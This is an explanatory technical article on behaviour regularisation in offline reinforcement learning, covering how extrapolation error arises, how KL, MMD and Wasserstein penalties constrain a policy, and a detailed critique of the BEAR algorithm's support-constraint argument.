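# Wasserstein, MMD and KL behaviour regularisation in offline reinforcement learning

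## Value errors in offline reinforcement learning, and the distances that keep a policy near its data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from a reward signal. The agent usually learns by trial and error, changing its behaviour after observing the results of its actions. In offline reinforcement learning, also known as batch reinforcement learning, the agent receives a fixed dataset of past decisions and their outcomes, produced by a person or another controller. It has to find a better way of acting from this dataset without trying anything out. This is most attractive where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) gives robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as examples.

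An offline agent has to estimate the value of actions that the dataset does not contain, and those estimates are often badly wrong. Behaviour regularisation methods address this by penalising or forbidding departures from the policy that produced the data, which requires a measure of how far apart two policies are. Measures that recur in the literature are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and the Wasserstein distance. These can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In October 2026, *LASER* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) still described the KL divergence as liable to be too restrictive, and the other two as liable to allow unseen actions.

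### States, actions and the Q-function

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, such as the joint angles and velocities of a robot. The agent takes an action a, such as a set of torques on the joints. The environment then returns a reward r and moves to a next state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives a probability distribution over actions for each state, written π(a|s). The agent seeks a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is often about 0.99.

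An offline dataset is a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′). The behaviour policy, β, is the distribution of actions in each state of that dataset. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) note in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this defines β even if several controllers contributed data. Since β is not known exactly, the usual substitute is a model that maximises the likelihood of the logged actions. Wu and colleagues call this model the cloned policy.

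To improve on β the agent needs to know which actions are good in the long run. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ drawn from π(·|s′)

The value of an action, in other words, is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next.

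Actor-critic algorithms learn the Q-function and the policy in alternation. The critic is a neural network for Q. For each transition in the dataset the algorithm draws an action a′ from the current policy in the next state, computes the target

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

and adjusts the network so that Q(s, a) moves towards y. The Q on the right usually comes from a slowly updated copy of the network, which steadies the training. Since the target contains the network's own estimate for the next state, the method has the name bootstrapping. The actor is the policy, and its update shifts probability towards actions with higher Q. Q-learning, an older method, has no separate actor and uses the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′. An algorithm cannot check every possible torque, so in continuous problems a trained actor approximates that maximum.

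The critic's update takes the state s, the action a and the next state s′ from the dataset, but the next action a′ comes from the policy and may never have been taken in s′. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the Q-function receives only states from the data during training, so only the action can be out of distribution, meaning rare or absent in the dataset for that state. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the trained policy runs in the real environment.

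### How maximisation selects errors and bootstrapping spreads them

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, used the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that a Q-function assigns to unseen state-action pairs. They traced it to three related causes. The dataset may contain nothing near the pair. Estimates of which states follow an action may be biased, because the dataset contains only a few samples of each outcome. And the training loss weights each transition by how often it occurs in the data, so the fit may be poor on the state-action pairs that the new policy visits.

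For problems small enough to store one value per state and action in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues proved that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of a substitute decision process. In that process, every action missing from the data ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its arbitrary initial value in the table. A neural network has no separate entry for each action, so the value of a missing action depends on how the network generalises from nearby state-action pairs.

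Maximising over actions produces overestimates even when extrapolation errors are not biased upwards. Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and the Q-function's estimate for each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average error is 0, but the highest of the ten estimates is +1 unless all ten errors are negative, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimate therefore almost always picks an overestimated one, and the state's value is estimated as 1 instead of 0.

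Bootstrapping then carries that false value of 1 backwards. The target for the state one step earlier includes γ times the false value, or 0.99, and a state fifty steps earlier on a path that leads there still receives about 0.6. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two stages, in which the maximum selects the optimistic error and the bootstrap propagates it, and adds that both also occur in ordinary online Q-learning. The offline case is worse because the selected action may lie outside the data.

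Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, wrote the accumulation as a recursion. Let ζₖ be the total error of the Q-function after k rounds of training, and δₖ the new error that round k introduces because the network does not fit its targets perfectly. Then

ζₖ(s, a) ≤ δₖ(s, a) + γ max E[ ζₖ₋₁(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum is over a′ and the expectation over s′. If δ never exceeded some constant, the total could still reach that constant divided by 1 − γ, which is a hundredfold amplification at γ = 0.99. And on out-of-distribution actions there is no reason for δ to stay small, because training never directly reduces the error there.

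A feedback loop can also make the overestimation worse. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) explains that neural networks are smooth, so raising the value of one action also tends to raise the values of its neighbours. Suppose an update that raises Q(s, a) by one unit also raises the overestimated Q(s′, a′) by κ units. The next target for Q(s, a) is then higher by γκ. The effect dies out if γκ is below 1, but the values grow without limit if it is above 1. An online agent would soon take the overestimated action, receive a lower reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot try the action.

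Experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues supported this. They trained DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, on stored data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The first experiment used a million steps from another agent's training run, with heavy exploration noise for wide coverage. In the second, an offline agent trained alongside an acting one on identical data. The third used data from a trained expert. In all three, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and in the shared-data experiment the gap appeared in every trial. Even with expert data, the offline agent soon moved to non-expert actions with optimistic values, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

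Kumar and colleagues found much the same with SAC, a later actor-critic algorithm, on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. SAC's actual returns were negative, while its Q-values were large and positive. A larger dataset did not fix the problem, which suggests that overfitting was not the cause. Levine and colleagues describe the typical pattern as "unlearning", in which the return improves at first and then falls sharply.

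These algorithms are old, but the tendency persists. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the actions in several datasets with the actions that maximised the learned Q-function. The logged actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size. The maximising actions were almost always at the limit of what the robot could do, outside the region that the logged actions span. Layer normalisation, which is commonly used to control a network's outputs, did not change this. The Q-function tends to continue in a straight line beyond the data, so if it rises along even one dimension of the action, its maximum is at the limit of that dimension.

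Offline Q-learning can still work without special protection against extrapolation error. Levine and colleagues cite one such system that learned to grasp objects with a robot arm from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice on the real robot improved it considerably. The damage from extrapolation error depends on how much of the action space the data cover.

### The regularised objective

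Behaviour regularisation changes the actor's update. Instead of maximising Q alone, the policy maximises

E[ Q(s, a) ] − α D(π(·|s), β(·|s))

averaged over the states in the dataset, with a drawn from π. D is the chosen divergence, and α ≥ 0 sets its weight. At α = 0 this is the ordinary actor-critic update, and as α grows the policy approaches β. The weight is a price, in units of return per unit of divergence, so a suitable value depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on D. Multiply all rewards by ten, and α has to grow tenfold to leave the solution unchanged. Partly for this reason the weight needs fresh tuning for each task and dataset, a practical cost that Zhang and colleagues stress in *LASER*.

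Some algorithms impose a limit, D ≤ ε, instead of a penalty with weight α. The weight α is then the Lagrange multiplier of the limit. For a given dataset, each ε corresponds to some α, at least when the problem is well behaved.

The penalty can also enter the critic. Wu and colleagues distinguish two designs. Policy regularisation subtracts the divergence only in the policy's objective, as above. A value penalty subtracts it in the Q-function's targets as well:

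y = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α D(π(·|s′), β(·|s′)) ]

A value penalty counts future divergence from the behaviour policy β as a future loss, so the learned policy avoids actions that lead to states where it would have to depart from β, even if its departure in the current state is small.

Keeping the policy close to β in each state partly constrains which states it reaches. Levine and colleagues report that if the KL divergence between the action distributions of the policy and β is at most ε in every state, the KL divergence between their distributions of visited states is at most of the order of ε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so this bound, which they call very loose, guarantees little. The better reason to regularise, given in the previous section, is that it keeps the actions in the critic's targets near the actions on which the critic trained.

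### The three distances

The KL divergence of π from β, in a fixed state, is

KL(π, β) = E[ log π(a|s) − log β(a|s) ], with a drawn from π

KL(π, β) is zero when π and β are identical, and infinite when π puts probability where β has none. Swapping the arguments generally changes the value. For a policy that always takes a single discrete action a in state s, KL(π, β) is −log β(a|s). An action taken one time in ten in the data gives a divergence of 2.30, and one taken one time in a thousand gives 6.91. The divergence does not depend on how good the action is or how close it is to a more frequent one.

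To estimate the KL divergence one draws actions from π and evaluates both densities there. The density of π is available if the policy has a convenient form, such as a Gaussian. The density of β is not, so the cloned policy has to supply it, and any flaw in the cloned policy goes straight into the penalty. (An alternative formula avoids the densities by training an auxiliary network, a discriminator.)

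MMD starts from a kernel k(a, b), a similarity score between two actions. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|a − b|²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width σ. The squared MMD is

MMD²(π, β) = E[ k(a, a′) ] − 2 E[ k(a, b) ] + E[ k(b, b′) ]

where a and a′ are independent draws from π, and b and b′ from β. It compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them. No density appears, only samples. Several samples from β in the same state are hard to come by, however. In a continuous problem the dataset rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so Wu and colleagues draw them from the cloned policy. MMD therefore frees the penalty from densities without freeing it from the clone.

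The Wasserstein distance treats the two distributions as piles of sand and asks how far the sand must travel to turn one into the other. For p = 1 or 2,

Wₚ(π, β) = ( min E[ |a − b|ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

where the minimum is over all transport plans, that is, all ways of pairing the probability mass of π with that of β. Wasserstein-1 is the least average distance, and Wasserstein-2 is the square root of the least average squared distance, so long journeys weigh more heavily in it. Wasserstein-1 has a second, equivalent form:

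W₁(π, β) = max over g of E[ g(a) ] − E[ g(b) ]

Here a comes from π, b comes from β, and g ranges over functions whose slope never exceeds 1. This version needs only samples, and one logged action per state is enough because each term is a plain average. However, it requires finding g, usually by training a discriminator.

The second form shows how MMD is related to Wasserstein-1. Levine and colleagues group both as integral probability metrics, which measure the largest difference between a test function's average under π and its average under β, over some class of functions. For Wasserstein-1, the class is the functions of slope at most 1. For MMD, it is a class of smooth functions determined by the kernel. Neither class allows a function to change much over a short distance. If two policies differ only by a small shift in their actions, every test function has similar averages under both,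 so the distance is small. The KL divergence compares densities point by point and ignores how far apart the actions are.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With the KL divergence, the regularised objective has an exact solution. Fix one state and drop it from the notation. The task is to choose the distribution π that maximises E[Q(a)] − α KL(π, β). Define

π⋆(a) = β(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ β(a) exp(Q(a)/α)

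The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and for continuous actions an integral replaces the sum. Now write out the KL divergence of an arbitrary π from π⋆. The logarithm of π⋆ is log β + Q/α − log Z, so

KL(π, π⋆) = KL(π, β) − E[Q(a)]/α + log Z

Multiply by α and rearrange:

E[Q(a)] − α KL(π, β) = α log Z − α KL(π, π⋆)

The left side is the objective. On the right, α log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. So the unique maximiser is π⋆ ∝ β · exp(Q/α).

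The solution π⋆ reweights β, multiplying each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value. As α grows, the factors become more equal and π⋆ approaches β. As α shrinks, π⋆ concentrates on the action with the highest Q among those that β takes. An action with β(a) = 0 also has probability 0 under π⋆, however large its estimated value.

The formula also gives a way to enforce a KL constraint without knowing the density of β. The logged actions are samples from β, so one can train a policy to imitate them, weighting each by exp(Q/α). Levine and colleagues call this an implicit constraint, and several algorithms of the period use it, including AWR and AWAC. Newer work such as *Value-Guidance MeanFlow for Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still bases weighted imitation on the same formula, with the normalising integral written out.

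### Distribution constraints and support constraints

A distribution constraint requires the policy's action probabilities to stay close to those of β. Limiting any of the three distances imposes such a constraint, at least when the distance is computed exactly. A support constraint is weaker, because it restricts the policy to actions that β takes with more than negligible probability but lets it choose them in any proportion. If a good action appears one time in a hundred in the data, a support constraint lets the policy take it every time.

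The definition has two versions, one meaningfully stricter than the other. Kumar and colleagues require π(a|s) to be 0 wherever β(a|s) is at most some small threshold ε. *ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) requires this only where β(a|s) is exactly 0.

*ReFORM* contains two short proofs about how distances relate to support in the strict sense. The first shows that any finite limit on the KL divergence keeps the policy π within the support of β. If π puts some probability on a region where β has none, the log ratio is infinite there, and so KL(π, β) is infinite. A KL limit is stricter than the support constraint requires, because a policy can stay within the support and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. For example, two Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and μ both have the whole line as their support, but the KL divergence between them is μ²/2, which grows without limit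 as μ increases.

That second half also shows a weakness in the strict definition. With μ = 10, the policy's typical action lies ten standard deviations from the centre of the data but still counts as within the support. When β has a Gaussian density, the strict constraint rules out no actions, so it restricts the policy only if a threshold is added.

The other proof shows that no positive limit ε on the Wasserstein-2 distance can enforce a support constraint, unless β already covers every possible action. It constructs a policy that satisfies the limit but leaves the support. The construction takes a small ball of actions just inside the edge of the support, with probability mass δ, and moves that mass a distance d to just outside. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the resulting policy and β is at most d²δ, so a small enough d satisfies any limit.

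Even a perfect support constraint leaves some value errors, because the Q-function can be wrong about actions in the data. In *LASER*, Zhang and colleagues show this on a two-dimensional toy task where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a target. Their policy could produce only actions within the support, but it still settled on a false peak of the Q-function and got stuck at the wall. Adding a reward for randomness kept the policy from collapsing onto that peak, and the agent reached the target. The example doesn't measure how common this failure is.

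### One state, three policies

The distances can give very different values for the same policy, as a small example shows. Suppose that in a single state actions are positions on a line, and that β takes action 0 with probability 0.9 and action 1 with probability 0.1. Action 1.1 never appears in the data. Policy A always takes action 1, and policy B always takes action 1.1. Policy C copies β but replaces action 1 with action 1.1, so it puts probability 0.9 on 0 and 0.1 on 1.1. The MMD column uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

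| Policy | KL from β | Wasserstein-1 | Wasserstein-2 | Squared MMD | Within the support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 1 | 2.30 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.637 | Yes |
| B: always 1.1 | infinite | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.747 | No |
| C: 0.9 on 0, 0.1 on 1.1 | infinite | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | No |

The KL divergence for A is log(1/0.1). Its Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.9, because a mass of 0.9 has to move from 0 to 1. The distance for C is only 0.01, because a mass of 0.1 moves 0.1. This example puts numbers into the construction from the *ReFORM* proof. A support constraint allows only A. By Wasserstein distance or MMD, C is by far the closest of the three to the data, although one time in ten it takes an action that does not appear in the data.

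As the kernel width approaches zero, the squared MMD rises to 0.02 for C and 1.62 for A, so C is still closer than A under a narrower kernel. C looks close partly because the shift is short and partly because it involves only a tenth of the probability. These are exact values, whereas Kumar and colleagues use an estimate from a handful of samples, which they argue tracks the support more closely.

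Suppose the only actions are 0, 1 and 1.1, and a Q-function estimates their values as 0, 1 and 2. The first two estimates are correct, but the true value of action 1.1 is far lower. Without regularisation, the agent adopts B. With a KL penalty, the formula in the previous section gives action 1 a probability of 0.23 at α = 1, 0.86 at α = 0.25 and more than 0.999 at α = 0.1. The policy moves towards A as α falls, and action 1.1 never receives any probability.

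With a Wasserstein-1 penalty, the best policy moves each piece of probability from its position b to whichever action a maximises Q(a) − α|a − b|. Moving from 1 to 1.1 gains 1 in estimated value and adds a penalty of 0.1α, so it is worthwhile for every α below 10. Moving from 0 to 1.1 gains 2 and adds a penalty of 1.1α, so it is worthwhile below about 1.82. The agent therefore stays with β when α is above 10, adopts C when α is between 1.82 and 10, and adopts B when α is below 1.82. No value of α makes it adopt A, the only one of the three policies that is both better than the data and safe. With a squared MMD penalty, C scores higher than β for every α up to about 1,000.

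More generally, a Wasserstein-1 penalty stops probability from moving away from the data only where the Q-function rises by less than α per unit of distance. Whether that is a defect depends on the Q-function's errors. If the Q-function is accurate just beyond the logged actions, then C is harmless, and the infinite KL divergence, which would be the same for an action at 1.1 or at 100, is too severe a penalty. If the Q-function keeps rising linearly beyond the data, the Wasserstein penalty works only if α is greater than the slope.

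The protection that the KL divergence provides also depends on knowing β. In practice, the density comes from a cloned policy, often a Gaussian. The Gaussian that best fits this β has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.3, and its density is positive everywhere. The penalty on action 1.1 is therefore finite instead of infinite, and the action's log density is only 1.06 below that of action 1. With the same Q-values and this Gaussian in place of β, π ∝ β · exp(Q/α) gives the untested action 1.1 a higher density than the tested action 1 for every α below about 0.95.

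## BEAR: the argument for constraining support rather than distribution

Kumar and colleagues made an influential early argument for support constraints in 2019, when they proposed BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction). They offered it as a less restrictive alternative to BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), which Fujimoto and colleagues had introduced about six months earlier.

### BCQ and its closeness to imitation

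BCQ extends a tabular form of Q-learning in which the maximum in the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) covers only actions that the dataset contains for state s′. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy batch-constrained if every state-action pair it visits is in the dataset. They proved that in a deterministic environment, a policy's value can be computed exactly from the dataset for every possible reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. They also proved that the restricted form of Q-learning finds the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. The second proof assumes that the dataset includes an action from every non-terminal state it reaches, as recordings of complete episodes do.

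In continuous problems the dataset seldom contains more than one action for the same state, so BCQ generates actions similar to the logged ones. It trains a generative model to reproduce the logged actions and samples n candidates from it. A second network shifts each candidate by at most Φ towards a higher value, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest Q. This is plain imitation when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and it turns into Q-learning as n grows and Φ approaches the width of the action range. In the original experiments BCQ was the only algorithm to match or beat the behaviour policy on every task. One of those tasks supplied only 100,000 transitions, from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its actions otherwise.

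Kumar and colleagues thought BCQ's constraint was too aggressive. They believed that BCQ implicitly keeps the policy's distribution close to that of the behaviour policy β, much as behaviour cloning does. They found that when the data came from a mediocre policy, BCQ's returns were often close to those of a cloned policy.

The survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) instead lists BCQ beside BEAR as a support constraint. Both descriptions are partly right, because BCQ combines a support constraint with a distribution constraint that loosens slowly as n grows. If Φ = 0 and the generative model is perfect, every candidate comes from β, so the policy never leaves the support. But n limits how much the policy can concentrate on a rare action. An action that β takes one time in a hundred appears among ten candidates less than one time in ten, however good it is. The KL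 divergence of the best of n draws from β is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 for n = 10. A positive Φ lets the policy step slightly outside both constraints.

### Near-uniform data and the lineworld

The main example against distribution constraints is a behaviour policy that is close to uniform. The data then include every action, so the Q-function can be trained on all of them, but a distribution constraint still requires the learned policy to act almost at random. With ten equally frequent actions, a policy that always takes the best one has a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.30, from β, whereas a support constraint permits it. Levine and colleagues add that ordinary actor-critic algorithms can do very well on such data with no constraint.

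Lowering the penalty weight α is one answer to this example. The solution π ∝ β · exp(Q/α) from the previous section becomes nearly deterministic as α falls, even if β is uniform. The example is therefore an argument against a tight constraint, and it extends to distribution constraints in general only if some other state needs the constraint to be tight.

Kumar (2020) described such a case, the lineworld, in *Data-driven deep reinforcement learning*. An agent starts at cell S on a line and can step left or right to reach a goal G, which lies to the right. Between S and G, the behaviour policy β steps left with probability 0.9, so both actions are in the data. To the left of S, stepping right is out of distribution. A policy that kept β's probabilities would take five steps right in a row only once in 100,000 attempts. If the penalty is weak enough to avoid this, the targets for cells to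 the left of S can use the untested step right, and an overestimate there may spread to S and send the agent the wrong way. The penalty needs to be weak between S and G but strong to the left of S. A single weight cannot provide both, whereas a support constraint gives the optimal policy.

The second half of this argument depends on the divergence. Under an exact KL penalty, an action that β never takes keeps a probability of zero, however small the weight α. Lowering α would therefore still exclude the untested action, while letting the agent prefer to step right between S and G once the advantage in value exceeds about 2.2α. The argument applies to KL only if the density comes from a clone that gives the untested action some probability, or if the data contain that action a few times with misleading outcomes. It applies more directly to the exact Wasserstein distance and to MMD, which BEAR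 uses, because both can be small for a policy outside the support.

### Two theorems

Kumar and colleagues expressed the trade-off for a general set Π of policies from which the algorithm may choose. Their modified Bellman update takes the maximum over policies in Π instead of over all actions. They call this a distribution-constrained backup, even when support defines Π. Choosing a policy from Π amounts to choosing an action in a modified decision process, so the standard proof that repeated updates converge still holds.

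Two constants describe Π. The suboptimality constant α(Π), which has nothing to do with the penalty weight α, measures the loss from excluding good policies:

α(Π) = max | T^Π Q⋆(s, a) − T Q⋆(s, a) |

Here Q⋆ is the optimal Q-function, T is the ordinary Bellman update with an unrestricted maximum, and T^Π is the update with the maximum restricted to policies in Π. The constant is zero if Π contains an optimal policy.

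The concentrability coefficient C(Π) measures how far the policies in Π can lead away from the states in the data. For each number of steps k, let c(k) be a constant such that, after k steps under any policies from Π, no state is more than c(k) times as probable as it is in the dataset. Then

C(Π) = (1 − γ)² Σ k γᵏ⁻¹ c(k)

with the sum over k from 1 upwards. The weights add up to 1, so C(Π) is an average of the c(k). Its smallest possible value is 1, which requires Π to contain only policies that reproduce the data's distribution of states at every step. It is infinite if some policy in Π can reach a state that the data lack.

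Now let δ(s, a) be an upper bound on the new error that any round of training introduces. The first theorem bounds the eventual gap between the value of the learned policy and the optimal value, averaged over starting states:

gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · C(Π) · E[ max E[δ(s, a)] ] + α(Π)/(1 − γ)

The outer expectation is over states in the data, the maximum over policies in Π, and the inner expectation over the actions of each policy. A larger Π raises the first term, because its policies can travel further from the data and choose actions with larger errors. It lowers the second, because fewer good policies are missing. (The proof in the appendix gives the first term an extra factor of 2, which the theorem omits.)

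A gridworld illustrates the compromise. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the bottom left, but the behaviour policy β heads for the bottom right, with a little random exploration. Kumar and colleagues mapped the errors of the Q-function under three choices of Π. With no restriction, large errors spread from rarely visited regions into well-covered ones. With Π reduced to β, which allows no policy improvement, the errors spread less, but the values were those of a bad policy. An intermediate set confined the errors to the poorly covered region and lost little in optimality. The experiment did not test a moderate KL penalty, which would also lie between the extremes.

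The second theorem concerns support sets. Let Π_ε be the set of policies that give probability 0 to every action with β(a|s) < ε. Then

C(Π_ε) ≤ C(β) · ( 1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f(ε)) )

where f(ε) is the smallest probability, in the data, of any state that a policy in Π_ε can reach. Raising ε shrinks the set, so a single number controls both sides of the trade-off.

The bound is finite but very large. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and f(ε) = 0.001, the factor in brackets is 1 + 99 × 0.95/0.001, or about 94,000, and the first theorem multiplies this by 9,900. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the guarantee is informative only if δ is below about one ten-millionth. Even f(ε) = 0.001 is an optimistic assumption, because probabilities add up to 1 and the policies in Π_ε could therefore reach no more than 1,000 states. On a robot with continuous joint angles, a single state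 usually has probability zero, so the theorem as proved does not apply.

Much of the bound's size comes from one loose step in the proof, which bounds the total variation distance between two state distributions by γ(1 − ε)/(1 − γ). That is 94 here, although the distance cannot exceed 1 by definition. A shorter argument gives a tighter bound. After any number of steps, each state has probability at most 1, and every reachable state has probability at least f(ε) in the data. So c(k) = 1/f(ε) is always large enough, and C(Π_ε) is at most 1,000.

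The theorem shows that a support set keeps C finite, but showing that it achieves a better compromise than a set of policies close to β in KL divergence requires an assumption about δ.

### Whether errors are bounded across the support

The first term of the bound depends on the worst action that Π allows in each state. Support constraints therefore work well only if the Q-function is roughly as accurate on an action that β takes one time in twenty as on its most frequent action. Kumar and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this. First, a deep network is expressive enough to fit all its training data, so its error should depend much more on whether an action is in the data than on how often it appears. Second, one can weight each transition by 1/β(a|s) in the training loss, so that rare and frequent actions count equally.

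The first reason is hard to reconcile with the third cause of extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues identified, a training loss that weights transitions by their frequency. It also leaves out noise. If one action supplies 5% of the samples in some region and another supplies 95%, the average outcome of the rarer action has a standard error about 4.4 times as large, assuming the outcomes are equally noisy. More network capacity does not help, because a network that fits its targets perfectly still reproduces that noise. The maximisation step then favours whichever estimate happens to be too high.

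Kumar and colleagues tried the reweighting, using a fitted model of β, on medium-quality data from two simulated robots. It helped little, and they suggest this may be because importance weights have little effect on neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. BEAR uses the unweighted loss, so its case for support constraints relies on the network being accurate for rare actions without any correction for their rarity.

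### The algorithm

BEAR is an actor-critic algorithm that uses several Q-functions and is built on either SAC or TD3, a successor to DDPG. Each round of training has four steps.

1. It draws a batch of transitions. For each next state s′, it samples several actions from a slowly updated copy of the actor.
2. It gives each sampled action a cautious value, a weighted average of the lowest and highest estimates among the Q-functions. The highest such value goes into the target, and every Q-function moves towards that target. BCQ uses the same device with two Q-functions. Wu and colleagues give BEAR's settings as four Q-functions, with a weight of 0.75 on the lowest estimate and 0.25 on the highest.
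3. It updates the actor to raise the minimum of the Q-functions, subject to an average MMD of at most 0.05 between the actor's actions and actions that stand for β. The mean of the Q-functions worked about as well as the minimum, and better on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot.
4. It adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the MMD. The multiplier rises when the MMD exceeds 0.05 and falls when it is lower. Kumar and colleagues kept its logarithm between −5 and 10, so the weight could range from about 0.007 to 22,000.

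The trained agent samples several actions from the actor and executes the one with the highest Q, which worked better than following the actor directly. This selection among candidates, much as in BCQ, makes the final policy more concentrated than the actor that the MMD limit constrained.

### MMD from four or five samples

As the previous section explained, a limit on exact MMD is a distribution constraint. A NeurIPS reviewer of Kumar and colleagues' paper asked whether the MMD limit was consistent with the definition of Π_ε, and said the limit looked similar to BCQ's constraint, which BEAR was meant to relax.

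They replied that using MMD directly would make the policy similar to β in distribution, but that BEAR estimates MMD from only a few samples. They argued that this estimate responds to differences in support while letting the relative densities vary, and that the number of samples plays the role of ε. They agreed that a theoretically robust method was still missing. The reviewer accepted part of the reply but still had reservations about clarity and novelty.

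Kumar and colleagues based this argument on a one-dimensional simulation. They computed the sampled MMD between a normal distribution and itself, using two separate sets of n draws, then replaced one set with draws from a uniform distribution with the same mean. With n up to about 10, the uniform distribution between −1.5 and 1.5 came out slightly closer to the standard normal than the normal did to itself. The same happened with a much narrower pair of distributions. Widening the uniform distribution to ±2 and then ±4 raised the estimate. They concluded that minimising the MMD pushes a policy to match a distribution's support when there are too few samples to reveal its shape.

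The result may instead reflect a bias in the MMD estimate. The estimate averages the similarities within each set, including each sample's similarity to itself, which is always 1, but the comparison between the sets has no such terms. For two sets of n draws from the same distribution, the expected estimate of squared MMD is therefore 2(1 − K)/n instead of 0, where K is the average similarity of two independent draws. The bias is smaller if one of the distributions is more concentrated. This lowers the estimate for the uniform distribution between −1.5 and 1.5, which has a variance of 0.75, compared with 1 for the normal and 5.3 for the uniform distribution between −4 and 4.

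The effect is clearer with BEAR's own settings. Kumar and colleagues report a Gaussian kernel with a parameter of 20, which their appendix calls a variance in one passage and a standard deviation in another. The table is calculated with 20 as the variance, which gives the narrower kernel. It assumes that β's actions come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it uses five samples from each of the two distributions being compared.

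| Policy | Exact squared MMD | Expected squared MMD from 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the distribution | 0 | 0.019 |
| Always the action 0 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Always the action 1 | 0.048 | 0.057 |

With five samples, the policy that always takes the mean action, 0, gets a lower MMD estimate than a perfect copy of the behaviour policy. To that extent the argument for few samples holds, because the policy can concentrate on one action, which a KL limit would forbid. But the policy that always takes action 1, only one standard deviation from the mean, gets an estimate three times as high as the copy's, whereas a support constraint would treat actions 0 and 1 alike. With a kernel this wide, the exact squared MMD is close to the squared difference between the two policies' means, divided by 20. A policy gets a low estimate mostly by staying near the average action and having little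 spread.

The bias also makes the threshold harder to meet. The square root of 0.019 is about 0.14, nearly three times the limit of 0.05, so in this example even an exact copy would usually violate the constraint. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues later found that BEAR almost never satisfied it.

Kumar and colleagues also gave a theoretical example, adapted from work on statistical tests. In it, a policy chooses uniformly among m² actions drawn from β. With a probability above 0.63, m draws from this policy contain no repeats, which makes them statistically indistinguishable from m draws from β. For a policy that puts some probability outside the support, they derive a positive lower bound on the MMD. The first half of the example shows that small samples carry little information, but its policy roughly copies the density of β as well as its support. Small samples also often miss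 departures from the support. If a policy chooses an action outside the support 10% of the time, five draws will include no such action 59% of the time.

Another gap between the theory and the algorithm comes from the samples that stand for β, which are drawn from a cloned policy. The clone is a tanh-Gaussian, a normal distribution whose draws pass through tanh, which squeezes them between −1 and 1. (BEAR computes the MMD before this squeezing, because tanh flattens out near its limits and the gradients almost vanish.) Like the Gaussian in the previous section, the clone has every possible action in its support, so a strict support constraint relative to it would forbid nothing. The clone reflects the data only in where its density is high, so a method that uses this information is sensitive to density.

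Later authors disagreed about the argument. Levine and colleagues repeated it as an intuition supported by experiments, but noted that MMD still converges to a distance between distributions. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which builds on BEAR, described the justification as largely empirical. In March 2025, *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* still presented BEAR's MMD as an approximation of a support constraint.

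### Results on random, medium and optimal data

Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. For each task, they collected three datasets of 1 million transitions: one from a uniformly random policy, one from a partly trained SAC agent, and one from a SAC agent trained to convergence. They compared BEAR with BCQ, TD3 without any constraint, a cloned policy, and KL-control, which penalises KL divergence from the behaviour policy. They ran every algorithm with five random seeds.

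On the medium data, BEAR beat BCQ and TD3 by large margins. KL-control usually did no better than the cloned policy. On the random data, BEAR exceeded the dataset's average return and TD3 often did well too, but BCQ did poorly. On the optimal data, TD3 failed, BEAR matched the expert's return, and BCQ and cloning roughly matched it. BEAR also did best on Humanoid, a harder task, with medium and random data.

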